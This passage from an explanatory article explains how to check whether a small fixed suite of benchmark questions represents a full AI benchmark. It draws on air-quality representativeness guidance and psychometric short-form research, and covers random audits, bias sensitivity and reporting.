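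With 20 models and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, each limit has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The limits apply only to systems like the ones compared.

### A tolerance set in advance

Bland and Altman advise deciding how large a difference would matter before collecting the data. European air-quality guidance has turned that idea into a formal procedure. A monitoring station measures pollution at one spot, and the authorities need to know which other places its readings describe. Ross-Jones, Tarrason and Janssen (2025), in *Guidance Document on the estimation of spatial representativeness*, recommend the following steps, whose main elements are now in EU law:

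1. Use an air-quality model to estimate the average concentration over a year at the station and everywhere around it.
2. Set an interval of 15% either side of the station's modelled value. If the pollutant's minimum tolerance is wider, use that instead.
3. Mark every place in the same air-quality zone where the modelled average falls within the interval. These places form the station's representativeness area, which can consist of separate patches.

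For a station with a modelled average of 34.8 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre, a 15% tolerance gives an interval of 29.58 to 40.02. For fine particles at 5.19 micrograms, 15% would be 0.78, so the minimum tolerance of 1 microgram applies and the interval is 4.19 to 6.19. Without the minimum, stations where the air is clean would represent unreasonably small areas.

The procedure centres the interval on the modelled value at the station, rather than the measured one, because the model may be biased. If the model overestimates by 20% everywhere, it gives 36 where the station measured 30. An interval around 30 would end at 34.5, so the station would fall outside its own area.

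Places outside every station's area are blank spots in the network. A benchmark evaluator could look for blank spots in a suite by listing the topics on which older models' scores differ from their suite score by more than, say, 5 points. The list would go out of date, just as a station's area can change over time. Ross-Jones and colleagues report that the areas for some street stations in Berlin stayed fairly stable, while the area for one in Brussels varied considerably.

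They also note that different sources can happen to produce similar concentrations. If traffic pollutes one street and a factory pollutes another, closing the factory will reduce pollution only on the second street. Two topics can likewise have the same average score for different reasons, and their scores will diverge if a new model improves on only one of them.

### Removing the overlap

When researchers cut a suite out of a complete record, the suite's questions also count towards the full score, which raises the correlation between the two. To see by how much, suppose a benchmark has N questions, a subset has n of them, and the results on different questions are independent and equally variable, with variance v. The number of correct answers then has a variance of nv in the subset and Nv in the benchmark. The covariance between the two counts is nv, because only the shared questions contribute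 to it. The correlation is therefore

r = nv / √(nv × Nv) = √(n/N)

For a subset with 20% of the questions, that is √0.2, or about 0.45. For the 39 medium-difficulty tasks out of the 89 in Terminal-Bench, it would be 0.66.

The overlap is harmless to someone who only wants the full score, since the measured questions really are part of it. But it exaggerates how well the suite represents the questions that nobody ran. To test that, the evaluator should correlate the suite with the *remaining* questions. If only summary figures are available, a formula does the same job:

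correlation with the rest = (r × b − a) / √(a² + b² − 2rab)

Here a and b are the standard deviations of the number of correct answers on the subset and on the full benchmark. If a is 3, b is 12 and r is 0.90, the correlation between the subset and the rest of the benchmark is 0.83.

Psychologists face this problem with short forms, which are abbreviated versions of clinical questionnaires and tests. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, criticised researchers for assuming too readily that the original's validity carries over to the short form. According to a partial summary of their list in *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction*, one of the errors is failing to show, in an independent sample of people, that the two forms overlap enough in what they measure.

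A recent example is *Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults*, which tested nine-item and six-item versions of an 18-item questionnaire. Both correlated very strongly with the full version, but the shared items alone would have produced correlations of 0.71 and 0.58 if all the items had been independent and equally variable. The short forms correlated at 0.70 and 0.60 with the items they left out, so they shared only 49% and 36% of their variance with those items.

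A second kind of overlap remains when both scores come from the same session. A lucky guess on a selected question raises both the short score and the full score. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* uses a formula to remove this shared error from its correlations. *A New Approach of Personality and Psychiatric Disorders*, which shortened a personality questionnaire, recommends giving people the two forms separately. With a language model, that means taking the suite's score from one run and the full score from another.

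*Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* considers separate testing correct in principle but doubts that it would change much, because tiredness and loss of motivation affect the long version more. Language models don't get tired, and if each question starts a new conversation, question order doesn't matter either. The main difference would then be random variation between runs.

A chosen subset can also be compared with random subsets of the same size. *Development and validation of a short form* compared its 12-item version of Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test for children, with 100 versions made of 12 random items. Every version shares 12 items with the full test, so overlap alone can't explain a higher correlation between the short form and the full test.

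### Systems unlike the earlier ones

Since a suite that works on models similar to those used to build it can fail on stronger ones, the evaluator should hold out several groups of systems when building the suite. One group might contain the strongest models, another the latest, and another all the models from one developer or all the agents with one scaffold. The evaluator should then report the limits of agreement separately for each group.

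Suppose the suite overestimates scores by an average of 0.2 points for 20 models held out at random and 6 points for the 10 strongest models. The average over all 30 describes neither group, though at about 2 points it looks acceptable. If the differences among the strongest models have a standard deviation of 2 points, their limits of agreement are +2 to +10, and these are the relevant limits for a new leading model.

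The held-out systems must not be used to choose the suite. NAAIMES gives similar advice about test questions. It describes adjusting prompts or settings on the data used for the final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests, as a starting point, reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test.

This check can't include systems that don't exist yet. If no available model can open very large files, the check won't reveal that the suite lacks questions about such files.

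### A random audit sample

An evaluator can check whether the fixed set is representative for a new model by also testing the model on a random sample of the unselected questions. Suppose the model scores 82% on the fixed set of 100 questions, then gets 148 right, or 74%, on 200 questions drawn at random from the other 9,900. The standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/200), or about 3 points, so a 95% interval for the unselected questions runs from 68% to 80%, which excludes the fixed set's score. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.01 × 82 + 0.99 × 74, or about 74%.

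Pooling the answers and reporting 230 out of 300, or 77%, would be a mistake because each audit question represents about 50 questions, while each fixed question represents only itself.

The audit gives good evidence that 82% is too high for this benchmark, but only weak evidence that the curator's method favours easy questions. If the 100 questions had also been drawn at random, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 5 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily arise by chance. The first result is enough for someone who only wants to use the score, but anyone who wants to build another suite the same way needs to know whether the method is biased, and should audit several suites to find out.

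NAAIMES recommends using power analysis to calculate how many test items an evaluator needs. An audit of 200 questions has roughly a 75% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points. It would need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. A small audit that finds no gap is only weak evidence that none exists. If the model had scored 81% on the 200 questions, the suite's score could still have been 6 points too high.

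The audit questions should be new each time, or at least secret, because developers could tune their models on a published set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST testing programme that withholds its datasets from developers for this reason. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but the questions may still be unrepresentative.

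Grades also need an audit. If a language model marks the answers, NAAIMES advises comparing its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The 200 audit questions all come from the benchmark, so they provide no evidence about the company's work.

### How much bias the conclusion can bear

Sometimes an audit is impossible because the other questions are private or nobody has recorded the work that makes up the target population. The evaluator can then ask how large the selection correlation in Meng's identity would have to be to change the decision.

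Suppose the pass mark is 75% and the model scored 82% on 100 of 10,000 questions. The decision is wrong if the suite is more than 7 points too high. At a true score of 75%, the standard deviation σ is 0.433, so the critical correlation is

ρ = 0.07 / (9.95 × 0.433) = 0.016

That number is easier to judge when converted into selection rates. If the true score is 75%, the model can answer 7,500 questions, of which the curator chose 82, or 1.09%. It can't answer the other 2,500, of which the curator chose 18, or 0.72%. The decision would be wrong if the curator was more than about one and a half times as likely to pick a question the model can answer as one it can't, which could easily happen if the curator preferred short, clear questions.

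Another check is to compare the critical error with known biases. In their PRISM experiment, Kawano and colleagues set the selection bias to match that of a typical online survey panel whose members volunteer. We compare errors in standard deviations because correlations from samples of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The error in PRISM was about 0.13 standard deviations, and the error needed to overturn the pass is 0.16. So the model would still pass, though narrowly, if the suite were as biased as such a panel.

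The same calculation works for comparing two models if Y is the difference between their results on each question. Suppose one model leads by 3 points on the suite and they disagree on about a fifth of the questions. A correlation of 0.007 would erase the lead, and a random draw typically produces a correlation of 0.01. That ranking would therefore be unreliable even if the curator had no bias, as the minimum detectable accuracy differences for subsets of this size also suggest.

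This calculation shows how much bias would matter, not how much there is.

### What a report should disclose

Guidance on sparse scores is still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft voluntary practices, including a section on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and recording the model version, provider and settings. But it treats as an open research question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, and it leaves agent evaluations, often the most expensive kind, to other documents.

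For the model in the examples, an adequate disclosure could still be short:

> The model answered 82 of 100 fixed questions correctly in one run. A curator chose the questions from a benchmark of 10,000, using the full results of twenty older models, and included too few about long documents. The suite's scores were 2 to 10 points too high for the ten strongest models held out when it was built. In a random audit of 200 other questions, the new model scored 74%, so the estimate for the full benchmark is 74%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 80%. There is no estimate for the company's own work because nobody has tested the model on it.

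The report should also link to the list of selected questions and, where secrecy allows, the result on each one, so that others can repeat the checks. If an announcement has room for only one figure, it should use the 74%, since most readers will assume it describes the whole benchmark.
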